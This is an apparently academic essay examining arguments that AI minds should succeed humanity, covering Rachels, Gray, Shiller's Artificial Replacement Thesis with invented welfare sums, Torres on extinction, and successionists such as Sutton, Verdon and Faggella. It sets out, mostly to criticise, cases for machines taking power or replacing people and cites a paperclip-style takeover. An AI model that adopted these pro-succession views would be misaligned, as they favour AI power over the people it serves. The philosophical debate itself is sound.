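Rachels replaced the doctrine of human dignity with what he called moral individualism, the view that how we may treat a being depends on its own characteristics, not on the groups it belongs to. On this view, treating two beings differently requires a difference between them that is relevant to the treatment. A doctor may give one patient penicillin and another a plaster cast because one has an infection and the other a broken arm. Being unable to read is a good reason to refuse someone a university place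 but not to torture them, because it is relevant only to the first.

Rachels imagined a chimpanzee who learns to read and speak English and wants to attend university classes. Somebody objects that the classes should be for humans only, because chimpanzees can't read. That is true of chimpanzees in general, but this one can, so it would be unfair to judge him by what is normal for his species.

We can put a machine in the chimpanzee's place. If it could suffer, having been built by engineers would not excuse tormenting it, because a being's origin does not affect whether its pain is bad for it. Moral individualism also makes cyborgs less puzzling. If a woman had replaced most of her brain with electronics, we would not have to decide whether she was still human before deciding how to treat her, because her moral claims would depend on what she could now feel, want and plan.

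The same view supports protecting living human beings. Each person can feel pain, and nearly everyone has plans, attachments and a future to lose. The arrival of a cleverer being would not change this, just as a patient's claim to an anaesthetic does not depend on being cleverer than the other patients. Rachels distinguished being alive from having a life, meaning a biography with hopes and projects, and he thought killing was wrong mainly because it destroys a life in that sense.

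This protection has gaps. Someone in a permanent coma is alive but no longer has a life in Rachels's sense, so moral individualism protects that person less than the belief that every human being bears God's image. And if richer lives counted for more, a rescuer at a fire might have to save a machine with an immensely rich mental life before a child. A moral individualist can avoid this result by adopting a threshold view of moral status, but moral individualism does not require one.

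Even if Rachels was right about all this, it would not follow that we should make way for successors. Moral individualism concerns the treatment of beings who exist. An unbuilt machine has no characteristics yet, and nobody wrongs it by not building it. To reach step 6, the argument also needs a principle about which beings it would be good to create.

It is less clear what moral individualism implies for partial reasons, such as a father's reason to favour his daughter. Read strictly, the view seems to exclude them, because being *his* daughter is not a characteristic like intelligence or the ability to feel pain. Yet in an essay on parents and children, Rachels allowed that parents may put their own children first when other children have similar needs, though they may not buy their children luxuries while others starve. He made no such allowance for species. There may be good reasons to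 treat the two cases differently, but Darwin didn't provide them, because his discovery that humans are related to apes doesn't settle how much loyalty we may show to closer relatives.

### Humanism as inherited Christianity

Rachels hoped that people who gave up the idea of human uniqueness would treat animals better. That would be moral progress, but Gray thinks the belief in progress is left over from religion. He calls humanism a post-Christian faith, by which he means the belief that human beings can use their growing knowledge to escape the limits other animals live within and make a better world than any before.

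Gray says that pagans expected the future to be much like the past and saw history as a series of cycles. Christians saw it as a story of sin and redemption, with salvation open to all. Modern humanists kept the story but replaced providence with progress and salvation with emancipation. Gray points out that early humanists were open about this. In the early nineteenth century the French thinkers Henri Saint-Simon and Auguste Comte invented what they called the Religion of Humanity, and they influenced both John Stuart Mill and Karl Marx.

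Gray argues that Darwin should have ended the belief that humans will become masters of their destiny, since nobody expects this of whales or gorillas. He thinks Darwin's theory caused such a scandal only because Christians had set humans apart from the other animals. In a Taoist, Shinto, Hindu or animist culture, where people already regarded animals as kin, it would probably have become part of the local mythology.

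Gray returned to the subject in *The Silence of Animals* (2013). In a passage quoted in First Things' *Humanist myths*, he writes that a strictly naturalistic view contains no hierarchy of value with humans near the top, only many kinds of animals, each with its own needs. He calls human uniqueness "a myth inherited from religion" that humanists have recycled into science.

This is a clear statement of step 3, but it depends on the words "strictly naturalistic". A person can reject God without accepting naturalism. She might still believe in moral truths that no science could discover, and Gray's passage gives her no reason to stop believing in them.

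### Nagel's objection

Thomas Nagel, who reviewed *The Silence of Animals*, is an atheist of roughly this kind. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012) he argued that the usual Darwinian picture cannot account for consciousness and reason. He suggested that nature might have a built-in tendency to produce minds, with no God behind it. Many reviewers found that suggestion hard to believe.

Nagel's objection to Gray does not depend on it. According to First Things, Nagel admires some of Gray's phrases but complains that Gray does not explain how our minds enabled us to create "the remarkable edifice of scientific knowledge". Gray insists that human minds do not reflect the order of the cosmos, but people can predict an eclipse centuries ahead, and that success needs an explanation.

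The objection matters because Gray's case relies heavily on Darwin. If human beings mostly tell themselves comforting myths, we need a reason to trust the theory of natural selection. Gray partly answers this in his foreword to *Straw Dogs*, where he says that he does not treat Darwinism as the final account of the human animal and uses it strategically to break up the humanist worldview. But then he can show at most that humanists who accept Darwin hold inconsistent beliefs, not which belief they should give up.

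King makes a related criticism in *Prophet of gloom*, asking why reasoning animals who can produce science can't also use their reason to improve their lot. Gray would reply that knowledge accumulates but ethics does not, because one generation can lose the ethical gains of the last. He has a point, since governments that had abolished torture have brought it back. But ethical gains still count while they last. The dispute over progress also doesn't settle whether human beings matter, since a pessimist who expects people to stay as foolish as ever may still love them.

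Nor does Nagel's objection give human nature back its special standing, since a machine might also come to understand the universe.

### Where a belief came from

Even if Gray is right that people believe in a special human worth because their ancestors were Christians, that wouldn't show that the belief is false. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. Dreams are an unreliable way to learn about molecules, but benzene does have a ring structure.

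Learning where a belief came from can still remove the reason for holding it. Suppose a man reads the time from a station clock and then learns that the clock stopped last week. The time he read may be correct, but he no longer has any reason to think so unless he has also seen a working watch. Gray's history could have the same effect on a non-believer whose only reason for thinking that humans matter is that everyone around her has always said so, and who learns that they were repeating a doctrine she rejects. It would have much less effect on someone who values human beings because of what she has seen of their lives.

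The history is also in some doubt. Gray makes a reasonable case that the modern belief in progress grew out of Christianity, but the belief that humans stand apart cannot be just a Christian leftover, because pagan philosophers held it centuries before Christ. Dixon notes that religious scholars often borrowed from Aristotle when they named reason as the divine element in human beings, and the tradition that Gray attacks in *Straw Dogs* begins with Plato.

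If a Christian origin were enough to discredit a belief, it would discredit many others besides human uniqueness, including some that the argument for successors needs. King quotes Gray's description of atheism as "a late bloom of a Christian passion for truth", so step 2, the claim that there is no God, would be as suspect as human uniqueness. The hope that machines will take intelligence further would be suspect too, since it looks very like the faith in progress that Gray mocks. And if the universe contains no ranking of creatures, machines do not rank above us either.

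### Gray on machines

Gray does mock that hope. In *Straw Dogs* he discusses the biologist E. O. Wilson's prediction that humanity will soon take control of its own evolution and alter even the emotions at the core of human nature. Gray thinks that scientists may well remodel human nature within a century, but that nobody will be in charge. He expects big business, organised crime and the hidden parts of government to fight over the technology, and he calls the result "another twist in man's fate".

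Gray expects artificial intelligence to arrive in much the same way. Flavorwire's *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Freer Than Us?*, which discusses his book *The Soul of the Marionette*, reports that he considers the path to it more or less inevitable because people cannot help themselves. He calls the makers of the first thinking machines "flawed, intermittently lucid animals". Publishers Weekly, reviewing the same book, quotes his view that the result "might well be human redundancy".

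Gray (2023), in *The human era is ending*, sees no reason why machines could not be conscious. Our minds evolved in a material world, he argues, so matter can be self-aware, and a mind in a machine would be no more mysterious than a mind in a cat. This is a fair reply to the view that no material thing could be conscious. But it doesn't show that a computer could be, because matter may need a particular structure to be conscious, as it does to photosynthesise.

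Gray thinks that conscious machines would shock people who believe that consciousness makes our species uniquely valuable. If consciousness were all that mattered about us, cleverer conscious machines would make us obsolete. But he thinks rival systems fighting like Homer's gods are more likely than a single superior mind taking our place. He calls the idea that evolution tends towards such a mind "a relic of monotheism". The rival systems might even destroy one another and leave human survivors living in the remains.

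Gray also has doubts about the successors that enthusiasts describe, which always know more than we do but are never funnier or more playful. He suspects that the enthusiasts are imagining inflated versions of themselves. He suggests that a sense of the absurd may be the only attribute unique to human beings. He can consistently say this while calling human uniqueness a myth. Peregrine falcons can do things that no other bird can, but that does not mean they rank above other birds.

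In the essay, Gray is most troubled that people might survive but stop living a recognisably human life. He imagines them giving up difficult friends for digital companions and losing the experience of being "a fleshly, mortal creature". They would lose, among other things, the glance that begins a love affair and the tune that seemed as if it would always be with them.

Gray's critics had already pressed him on the word "mortal". In a 2010 debate that King describes, the novelist Martin Amis suggested that Gray's talk of humans as mere animals overlooked their awareness that they will die. Gray admitted that death should have been more central to his books. A machine with back-up copies, or a descendant who never aged, might never have that awareness. Gray would be sorry to see short, anxious lives disappear, though he doesn't claim that they are objectively better than endless ones. He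 is living such a life himself, so his regret looks like a reason based on partiality, the sort that step 4 leaves out.

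## Shiller: the case for replacing humanity with happier beings

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that once we can build beings with much better lives than ours, we should let humanity die out and leave the planet's resources to them. Shiller would understand Gray's regret, since he thinks it natural to want human beings always to be around. But he would not let it decide the question, because he doubts that anyone can find a weighty justification for that wish. His argument is the fullest one for steps 4 to 6. It never appeals to the absence of God, because its reasons all concern how well future lives would go.

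### Two assumptions about machines

Shiller first assumes that we will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose. His list includes consciousness, emotion, personal relationships, creativity, free will "in whatever sense we have it", and philosophical, religious or artistic insight. Artificial beings could then fall in love and write novels full of self-doubt.

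Shiller argues only briefly, in a footnote, that artificial beings could have experiences. Artificial devices already do some of the work that neurons do. If neurons control everything we do, and devices can replace them all, then the right arrangement of devices would act just as we do. We attribute experiences to other animals because they behave somewhat as we do and similar processes seem to cause their behaviour. Shiller thinks the same reasoning would apply to such a machine, though he allows that this is debatable.

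He also assumes that building these minds without our vices would be comparatively easy. Natural selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. So our joints ache, we want things we cannot have, and we are often cruel to one another. Designers could leave all this out and make beings who were wise, caring, good-humoured and permanently healthy.

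The second assumption is more doubtful than Shiller allows. He pictures engineers choosing a mind's traits, but today's most capable AI systems learn from human writing, which contains plenty of cruelty and prejudice. So a machine could pick up human vices even though it never went through natural selection.

### Harming the future and failing to help it

Shiller's main moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, is that we should make future generations much better off if we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who those generations will be. He defends it by comparing it with the more widely accepted Future Nonmaleficence Principle, which forbids us to gain something for ourselves if future generations would lose far more, again even if our choice changes who will exist.

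Both principles need that last condition because of the non-identity problem. Suppose a country must decide whether to burn its coal or leave it in the ground. The decision affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. A couple who conceive a month later have a different child. After two centuries, perhaps nobody alive would have existed under the other policy.

A woman living among the floods that the coal caused might have a hard life that is still worth living. She cannot complain that burning the coal made her worse off, because she would never have been born if the country had left it in the ground. Yet most people think burning it was wrong.

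Shiller concludes that the wrong must consist in bringing about a worse-off generation when we could have had a better-off one, not in lowering any particular person's welfare. But if those are the only two options, avoiding the worse-off generation and choosing the better-off one are the same act. Breaking a living man's leg is clearly different from failing to pay for his holiday, but Shiller thinks there is no such difference between harming people and failing to benefit them when the choice determines who will exist.

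One could try to restore the difference by appealing to the normal course of events, and say that we must not make the future worse than it was going to be but need not make it better. Shiller replies that when the future depends so heavily on our choices, it is not obvious what "was going to be" means. That is a good reply about energy policy, where there may be no normal course, but it is less convincing about replacement, since people have always had children. Still, anyone who relies on this would have to explain why the normal course matters morally.

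Shiller also points out that almost every large policy will do some good and some harm in the far future. If only the harms counted, we could hardly do anything, so the benefits must have some weight. This is true, but a benefit can justify a harm without being something we have to provide. A surgeon may cut a patient open to cure her, but it doesn't follow that the surgeon must spend every weekend curing strangers.

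### The thesis and its limits

Shiller extends Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, the principle that people choosing between possible children should select the one they expect to have the best life. Shiller sees no reason to restrict the choice to biological children. He argues that if artificial offspring would have better lives, we should choose them, and that being made of silicon makes no moral difference. He adds that the case grows stronger with time, because every later generation would share the benefit.

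Shiller concludes that when we can design artificial creatures whose lives are significantly better than human lives, and who use resources more efficiently, we should bring about our own extinction to make room for them. He calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

Shiller's proposal is less violent than it sounds. He rules out forcing the change on anyone and doesn't ask anyone to commit suicide. Humanity could end with a single generation that raised artificial children instead of biological ones, or it could shrink gradually. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and a population of eight billion would take about a thousand years to disappear. Shiller says the last humans need not be lonely, because they would have their artificial offspring for company.

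Shiller claims only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent" thing for the species to do, not that it would be wrong to carry on. A right to reproductive autonomy might allow people to have human children. So he can accept that we are permitted to favour human beings while arguing that we have better reason not to.

### An invented example

A made-up example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose the Earth has 100 units of resources. A human life uses 1 unit and has a welfare of 60, so the Earth can support 100 people, with a total welfare of 6,000. An artificial life uses a quarter of a unit and has a welfare of 90, so the Earth can support 400 of them, with a total welfare of 36,000. If the last human generation loses 500 through sadness and disruption, replacement still yields 35,500.

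Most of the gain comes from the larger number of artificial lives that the same resources can support. If those lives were no better than ours, at 60 each, their total would be 24,000. Even at 20 each, it would be 8,000, which exceeds the human total of 6,000 by more than enough to offset the losses from the transition. Someone who cared only about totals would therefore have to welcome successors whose lives were a third as good as ours. Shiller's thesis is more limited because it requires the new lives to be significantly better than ours. That requirement makes most sense if we care about how well each life goes as well as total welfare.

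The machines might also turn out not to be conscious, in which case they would have no welfare at all. Let *p* be the chance that they are conscious. On totals, replacement wins if:

*p × 36,000 − 500 > 6,000*

That is true whenever *p* is greater than about 18%. Someone who cares about average welfare, and ignores the cost of the transition, needs a much higher chance:

*p × 90 > 60*

Here *p* must be greater than about 67%. Some philosophers think we should count only the people who will exist whatever we do. On their view, replacement is a loss of 500 at any value of *p*, because the artificial beings gain nothing by being brought into existence.

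### Three objections

Shiller considers the objection that imperfection is good for us. Achievements matter partly because they are difficult, and a life without obstacles might be happy but empty. He accepts this, but replies that artificial beings could have obstacles too. We could make them mortal, give them gambling problems, or have them look for love and usually fail. He adds that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if human beings already had exactly the right amount of misery, since some of our misfortunes, such as susceptibility to cancer, are ones nobody feels lucky to have.

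The reply is strong, though it puts the designers in an odd position. An artificial man who keeps failing at love, unlike a human one, could find and blame the engineer who gave him his temperament, and he might not accept that it was for his own good.

Another objection is that we could improve human beings instead of replacing them. Shiller answers that it would probably be easier to start again, because our bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair. Human bodies would also still need food and space. If medicine raised every human life in the invented example to 90, the human total would be 9,000, still far below 36,000, but the averages would be equal. If we compare averages, then, Shiller's case against improved humans depends on his engineering prediction that improving them will be harder than building something new. A reader who preferred cyborg successors to artificial ones could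 reasonably wait to see whether that prediction came true.

The last objection is that human beings add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller replies that artificial beings could differ from one another far more than people do. Humanity has also destroyed a great deal of natural diversity, and a machine civilisation might return much of the Earth to nature. Shiller adds that it may be unfair to create people with worse lives just for variety, and that a few small communities would be enough if variety does require humans.

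These replies do not fit together well. If it is unfair to create worse-off people for the sake of variety, it is also unfair to keep small communities of them for that purpose. Shiller also says in a footnote that the case for eradicating all animal life on Earth is about as plausible, because wild animals suffer so much. Anyone who agreed could not also offer to give the land back to nature.

Still, the small communities are worth considering as a compromise, because they would lower the total only slightly. If humans kept 5 of the 100 units, the total would fall from 36,000 to 34,500, or about 4%. Many people who dislike Shiller's conclusion would dislike it much less if it left room for a few million humans who wanted to carry on.

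### Whether the successors would feel anything

At the end of the paper, Shiller suggests three points at which a sceptic might reject the argument. One is to deny that we can create artificial minds, or that we could ever know we had done so. He calls this very reasonable, but warns that it does not settle the moral question. Someone who objects to replacement only on the grounds that machines cannot feel will have no objection if it turns out that they can.

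Experts disagree about whether AI can be conscious. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, reported in *AI and Consciousness*, 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. Seth, Block and Tononi (2026), in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, argue from neuroscience that intelligence alone is not enough for experience. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, doubts both that AI is obviously not conscious and that it probably already is.

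Shiller has since worked on the problem with Duffy and other colleagues. Their *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) combines 13 perspectives on consciousness with experts' judgements about some 200 features that a system might have. They started with a one in six chance that a system is conscious and adjusted it using the evidence. The chance fell to 8% for the language models of 2024 and rose to nearly 50% for chickens. Perspectives that emphasise resemblance to living things put the language models at about 2%, while one that emphasises complex thought put them at 57%.

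Taken at face value, 8% is below the 18% threshold for replacement on totals in the invented example. But Shiller and colleagues warn against taking it at face value, because it depends so much on the starting probability. By their estimate, the evidence was a little under half as likely if the models were conscious as if they were not. Someone who started at one in six would end at 8%, while someone who started at even odds would end at about 30%, so only the second person would accept replacement on totals. Both figures are also about existing models, while the question here is about machines that nobody has built yet.

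Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, also found that the result was sensitive to their assumptions. Their estimates of the probability that current language models are conscious ranged from less than 1% to about 80%. They think much of the disagreement is about which level of description matters: what a system does, how it computes, its physical causes, or its life as an organism. They also note that many features associated with consciousness overlap with those needed for general intelligence. If so, machines may become better candidates for consciousness as they become more capable, even if no one is trying to make them conscious.

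With this much uncertainty, it seems reckless to act on an expected total. At a 20% chance of consciousness, replacement has an expected value of 6,700 and comes out ahead. But there would also be an 80% chance of creating a busy civilisation in which nobody felt anything, and by then there might be no humans left to correct the mistake. Waiting would sacrifice comparatively little. If the future holds a thousand generations, delaying replacement by ten to learn more about consciousness gives up only about 1% of the possible gain.

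Machines that suffer would be worse than empty ones. Chandaria and colleagues cite the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's fear that conscious machines could suffer on a vast scale, since people can copy them and run them at high speed. If the artificial beings in the example are certainly conscious, but the designers may have blundered and given each a welfare of −90, replacement produces more total welfare only if the chance of a blunder is below about 41%. Shiller's argument therefore depends a good deal on the assumption that vices and miseries are easy to leave out.

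### Irreplaceable value and debts to the future

The sceptic could instead say that human beings have a value that nothing else can replace. Shiller thinks the obvious source of this value is naturalness, since by definition no designed being could have come from undirected natural forces. He considers it ad hoc to treat that as our chief virtue, and he is probably right, since people do not usually love their friends for having undirected origins.

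Mogensen notes that some philosophers want to prevent extinction to conserve something valuable, not to increase the number of happy lives. Johann Frick, for instance, thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake, as a great work of art might be. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) argues against all such views.

Fanciullo asks us to imagine a future in which every life is just barely worth living, and then to change the lives one at a time until every life is just barely *not* worth living. At some point, the bad lives begin to outweigh the good ones. If humanity has extra value of its own, that value could make up the shortfall, and it would be better for humanity to continue even though its members' lives were bad on balance. Fanciullo finds this implausible. A defender could say that the extra value counts only while the balance of welfare is positive, but he thinks this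 restriction is arbitrary.

This is awkward for Frick, because people with bad lives would suffer for the sake of a value that others see in the species. But the difficulty arises in cases where human lives are, on balance, not worth living. Someone could think humanity's own value is too small to justify much misery but large enough to matter when human lives are good and artificial lives would be better. Fanciullo also sets aside reasons based on people's attachments. Even if he is right that humanity has no extra value in itself, human beings might still have partial reasons to want it to continue, because they side with their own species or cherish what already exists.

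Shiller mentions attachment, but he classes it with biases in favour of one's own sex, subculture or race, and asks readers to set it aside. That assumes what he needs to show, since few people would call it a bias when parents favour their own children. His principle also applies only when we would lose comparatively little, and the end of humanity would itself be a loss to people who care deeply about its future. Shiller considers how comfortable the last generation would be, but they could be comfortable and still lose what they most wanted.

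The last way to resist Shiller's argument is to say that we owe little to future generations, which Shiller calls an extreme view with few adherents. But the sceptic needs only the much milder claim that nobody has an interest in being brought into existence. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) report in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that T. M. Scanlon, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Frick all hold this view. Finneron-Burns and Frick still think that causing human extinction would be wrong, for other reasons. If the claim about interests is right, we do not wrong a machine by never building it.

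A landlord who knows that someone will move into a flat next month ought to repair the gas leak, whoever the tenant turns out to be, but he has no duty to search the city for the tenant who would enjoy the flat most. Similarly, we might owe clean air and a stable climate to whoever comes after us without having to choose our successors for their capacity for joy. The comparison does not solve the non-identity problem, because tenants exist whether or not they get the flat, while the woman among the floods would not have existed without the coal. But it does suggest that a person can accept Shiller's duty not to ruin the future and still doubt his duty to fill it with the happiest possible beings.

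### Torres on extinction by superintelligence

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, asks what would be bad if a machine far cleverer than humans killed everyone. Nearly everybody agrees that the suffering and early deaths would be terrible, but people disagree about whether anything else would be bad. Torres separates *going* extinct, a process, from *being* extinct, the condition that follows, and sorts views by what they imply about being extinct.

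On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the process of going extinct, so it wouldn't be bad if it happened because everyone freely chose not to have children. Further-loss views add that humanity's absence would also be bad, for instance because of the happy lives, art and science that would never exist. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held a view like this. He saw nothing wrong with celibacy, but thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Pro-extinctionists think the world would be better without us, although most condemn killing anyone to bring that about.

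Shiller rules out force, so his thesis passes the test that almost everyone accepts. Torres's distinctions otherwise bear most directly on the Future Beneficence Principle. An equivalence theorist does not object to a gentle, voluntary extinction but may see no reason to bring one about. Torres gives the example of Jan Narveson, who thinks morality is about making people happy rather than creating happy people. Narveson would find Shiller's proposal permissible but see little point in carrying it out.

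Further-loss theorists who care about the total amount of welfare are likely to agree with Shiller, because artificial beings could replace the lost welfare many times over. The reasoning that leads Sidgwick to consider extinction a catastrophe could also imply that replacement would be very good. Further-loss theorists who care about something particular to human beings could accept replacement less easily.

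Torres also notes that some definitions of humanity are wide enough to include successors like Shiller's. Nick Bostrom defines it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count as human any descendants with at least our moral status, including non-biological ones. Someone who wanted there to be human babies would find little comfort in such definitions. To keep the issue clear, Torres concentrates on a superintelligence that has no moral value of its own. This sets aside Shiller's first assumption, so a conclusion about that case does not apply to Shiller's.

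Torres also thinks that people who knew humanity was ending might suffer a despair that no ordinary disaster causes, and cites the philosopher David Benatar's worry that the final generation could be miserable. Shiller answers that the last generation would have their artificial offspring. If only total welfare counted, it would hardly matter who was right. In the invented example, replacement would produce more welfare unless the last generation's losses reached 30,000, five times the welfare of everyone alive. But Shiller's principle applies only if we would lose comparatively little ourselves, so a much smaller amount of despair could be enough to keep it from applying.

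Torres mostly accepts the equivalence view but has some sympathy for a further-loss view and for some of the pessimists' reasons. Torres can therefore oppose building machines that might kill us because of the deaths alone, without thinking that human absence would be a tragedy.

### Whether a theist could agree

Shiller's argument does not require atheism. A believer can care about the welfare of future generations and accept that artificial minds might be conscious. Belief in souls need not conflict with the argument either, since God could give souls to machines. Chandaria and colleagues require only that some discoverable rule link a system's organisation to its experience, whatever consciousness ultimately is. If God reliably gave souls to anything with the right organisation, there would be such a rule.

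Believers may have more trouble with Shiller's two assumptions taken together. Many of them explain human wickedness by saying that not even God could create free beings and guarantee that they would always choose well. If so, engineers could give machines free will or guarantee their kindness, but not both. Shiller could reply that people are free only in a sense that allows others to shape their characters, and that his machines need no more freedom than that. A theist who agreed would have to find another explanation for human wickedness.

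Belief in an afterlife could also change the calculation of total welfare. If human beings can enjoy eternal happiness and machines cannot, a single human birth might add more welfare than all the artificial lives the Earth could hold. A believer who judged outcomes by total welfare would then have a very strong reason to keep humanity going, unless she expected most people to go to hell. Either way, God would matter to the argument because of what happens to people after they die, and she could still agree with Shiller that welfare is what counts.

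## The successionists: artificial minds as humanity's rightful heirs

Two years before Shiller published his paper, the technology billionaires Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk reportedly argued about the same question at a birthday party. Page accused Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring human beings to the digital life forms of the future, and Musk agreed that he was pro-human. The quarrel apparently ended their friendship. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes Business Insider's account of it in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024).

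Musk has since sounded more like Page. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for "a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace us. Musk didn't quite say that, since people could send such machines to the stars and remain on Earth.

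In September 2025 the journalist Sigal Samuel, who wrote about successionists for Vox, attended an invitation-only symposium on the subject in New York. The guests included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that shape American AI policy. Not all the guests called themselves successionists, and one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to remain a tool. So the guest list is good evidence that people in the industry are interested in the idea, but weaker evidence that they believe it.

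Successionists claim that artificial minds will take over no matter what we do, that this would be good, and that resisting it is prejudiced. Someone could accept the first claim and still find the prospect dreadful.

### Whether succession is inevitable

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped to found reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

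1. No government or organisation speaks for all humanity, and people disagree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that either AI or humans augmented by AI will succeed us. So even if he is right, the successors might be cyborgs.

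The first step is weaker than it looks. In 1987, countries agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although there was no world government. An agreement to limit AI would be much harder, because each country would be giving up wealth and military power, but Sutton's argument works only if it is impossible. The fourth step is also doubtful, because the cleverest people rarely end up in charge of the others. Sutton could reply that the gap between machines and people will be more like the gap between people and apes, and we have power over apes. But apes did not design us, and we have some chance to decide what goals machines will have.

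Some people who think succession is inevitable do not welcome it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with someone building AI at a large laboratory who expected a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently and saw no way to stop it. He said this was not his preferred outcome, though he thought it better than everyone dying.

Patel accepts all four of Sutton's steps but doesn't find them reassuring. If we expected the next generation of humans to be Nazis, he says, we would worry about handing them power, even though they were human. Sutton replies that most people have little influence over the world, and that humanity's record is poor enough to make him open to change. Patel answers that a Russian unhappy with the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change the Bolsheviks planned.

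Sutton says that any change should be voluntary. This fits badly with the first step of his argument. If succession is inevitable because people cannot agree, some of them will presumably refuse it, and it will happen to them anyway.

### Cosmic stages and the laws of physics

Sutton also thinks succession is something to be proud of. Taking "the point of view of the universe", he describes four great stages in its history. Dust gathers into stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. He thinks the last change matters because living things only replicate. Parents can produce an intelligent child without understanding how intelligence works, but designers who understood it could change it however they liked.

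This is not a good description of current AI. Engineers train their systems on huge amounts of data and don't fully understand the result, much like the parents in Sutton's account. Even if they understood everything, a later stage would not necessarily be a better one. Sutton's talk abstract, *The future of AI*, calls AI the inevitable next big step in the universe's development and concludes that we should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But an inevitable step isn't necessarily one to be proud of. Most middle-aged people will reach old age, and although they may need courage to face it, few are proud of it.

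Guillaume Verdon, a physicist known online as Based Beff Jezos, tries to derive a direction for the universe from thermodynamics. In 2022 he founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement to advance technology as fast as possible. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit quotes Verdon's argument that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more useful energy and turn it into entropy (roughly, disorder). Verdon infers that the universe favours futures in which more of this happens, and he wants people to help it along. Alexander quotes an e/acc website that declares "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure".

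Even if Verdon is right about the physics, it shows only what is likely to happen. A forest fire dissipates stored energy much faster than the living trees did, but it does not improve the forest. A universe with no useful energy left would be cold and lifeless. Verdon presumably cares about the intelligent beings who might appear before then. If so, he values intelligence, and he needs another argument to show that we should value it above human beings.

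### Faggella's flame

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who organised the New York symposium, talks more about value than about physics. According to a Wired report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be to create an intelligence so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer" to let it determine the future of life. He calls such a being a worthy successor. His speech in New York, as Samuel reports it, contains an argument along these lines:

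1. Consciousness, with the experience and moral value it brings, is like a flame, and perhaps nothing else in the universe is as rare or as precious.
2. At present, humanity is the torch that carries this flame.
3. AI might carry it much further, and enjoy kinds of bliss and value that we cannot imagine.
4. So we should let AI carry it, even if humanity comes to an end.

Faggella put the last step as a question, but the applause suggests that his audience knew which answer he had in mind.

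The argument assumes that the machines would be conscious. Yet TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes Faggella's definition of a worthy successor, which would have more "capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value" than all of humanity. The word "subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from the other three. Alexander describes a machine that is intelligent, capable and hard to destroy but has no moral value. It kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, and it has no consciousness, art or interest in philosophy.

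A second assumption is that the old torch of consciousness has to go out once a new one is lit. To get from spreading consciousness to replacing humanity, Faggella needs a further reason why humans and machines could not both carry it, for instance that they would compete for the same resources. If consciousness is as rare as he says, that is also a reason to make sure machines have it before giving up humanity.

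The image of a flame also suggests that it doesn't matter who is conscious, since one flame is as good as another. But if a village church closes, a better choir in the next valley may not console a woman who loved the singing there. Faggella might call her attachment parochial, but he would then be assuming that only impartial reasons count, which is the premise missing from step 4 of the main argument.

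Finally, he assumes that more impressive beings matter more. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers which theories would imply this. If moral standing depends on the capacity for pleasure and pain, for instance, a machine capable of vastly more happiness than we are might deserve much more weight. But a stronger claim to our concern need not bring a right to rule, just as needing the most urgent treatment doesn't give a patient authority over the hospital.

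The research organisation Forethought offers a reason for letting machines rule that doesn't depend on their moral standing. It argues that AIs will make much better decisions than we do about many important matters. It favours AIs that would keep revising their values through careful philosophy, because it thinks a future tied to something like present human values would probably miss almost all its potential value. But people can benefit from better judgement without giving up the final say. A patient who asks for a surgeon's advice still has the right to refuse the operation. Forethought would have to show that people would reject good advice so often, and with such harm, that they ought to give up that right.

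### The charge of prejudice

Page's accusation is wrong about some people who prefer humans, because they would accept machines as successors under the right conditions. Alexander, for example, tells an optimistic story in which robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, make art we could not understand, quarrel about politics and remember their human ancestors fondly. To accept them as successors, he would want to know that they were conscious, that they were separate individuals rather than one vast mind, and that they cared about things like art and philosophy. He doubts that such AIs will appear by default. Music, for instance, may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work, so a machine built for some other purpose might not care about it.

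But Alexander would still feel some resistance even if the machines met all his conditions. He imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet on its way to kill us and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and just as conscious. He asks whether we should use a computer virus that could stop them, and bets that even Page would side with the humans. He adds that it would be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out.

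Alexander argues that rights to life, liberty and property outweigh the aliens' superiority. That is a good reason to resist killers, but most of the successionists' arguments do not require killing anyone. The aliens in the example could instead settle peacefully on empty land and have large families, while humans have fewer and fewer children until no humans are left. The aliens would not have violated anyone's rights, so a person who still minded the outcome would need another reason.

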